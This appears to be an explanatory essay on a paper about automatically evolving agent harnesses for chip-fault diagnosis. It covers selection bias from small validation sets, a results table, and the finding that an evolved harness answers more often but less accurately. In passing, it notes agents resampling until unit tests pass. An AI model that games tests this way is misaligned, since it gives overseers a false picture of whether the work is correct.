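In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) show how misleading a small validation set can be. At NVIDIA, they evolved harnesses for agents that look for the cause of faults in chip designs. One harness raised the average score from 0.375 to 0.725 on four tasks kept out of the search. They then ran it and the original harness twice on all 12 tasks. Each harness solved two tasks in each run. The new harness's average score was 0.008 higher than the original's in one run and 0.025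 lower in the other.

Choosing a winner by its score on four tasks makes this likely. Suppose 20 harnesses are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. There is a 72% chance that at least one solves all four, and that one will look like a large improvement. The same thing happens with unit tests when an agent resamples until something passes.

In their main experiment, Seyoum and Mittur ran three harnesses five times on each of the 12 tasks, using the model Kimi K3.

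| Harness | Attempts completed (of 60) | Correct attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Evolved, searches based on evidence | 58 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Evolved further, searches in batches | 60 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

The search had used these same 12 tasks, so the results should favor the evolved harnesses. But the first evolved harness completed 24 more attempts and got only three more right. The share of completed attempts that were correct fell from 50% to 34%. Someone who has to act on each diagnosis could be worse off with a harness that always gives an answer than with one that often fails to finish.

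Later edits also lost some of what earlier ones had gained. The two evolved harnesses together solved 11 of the 12 tasks, but each failed on some that the other could solve. Seyoum and Mittur therefore recommend keeping an archive of harnesses instead of only the latest winner. Part of the archive's advantage is that two harnesses get ten attempts at each task, while one gets five. An agent would also need a way to pick the right harness for a new task, or an evaluator that can identify which harness's answer is correct.
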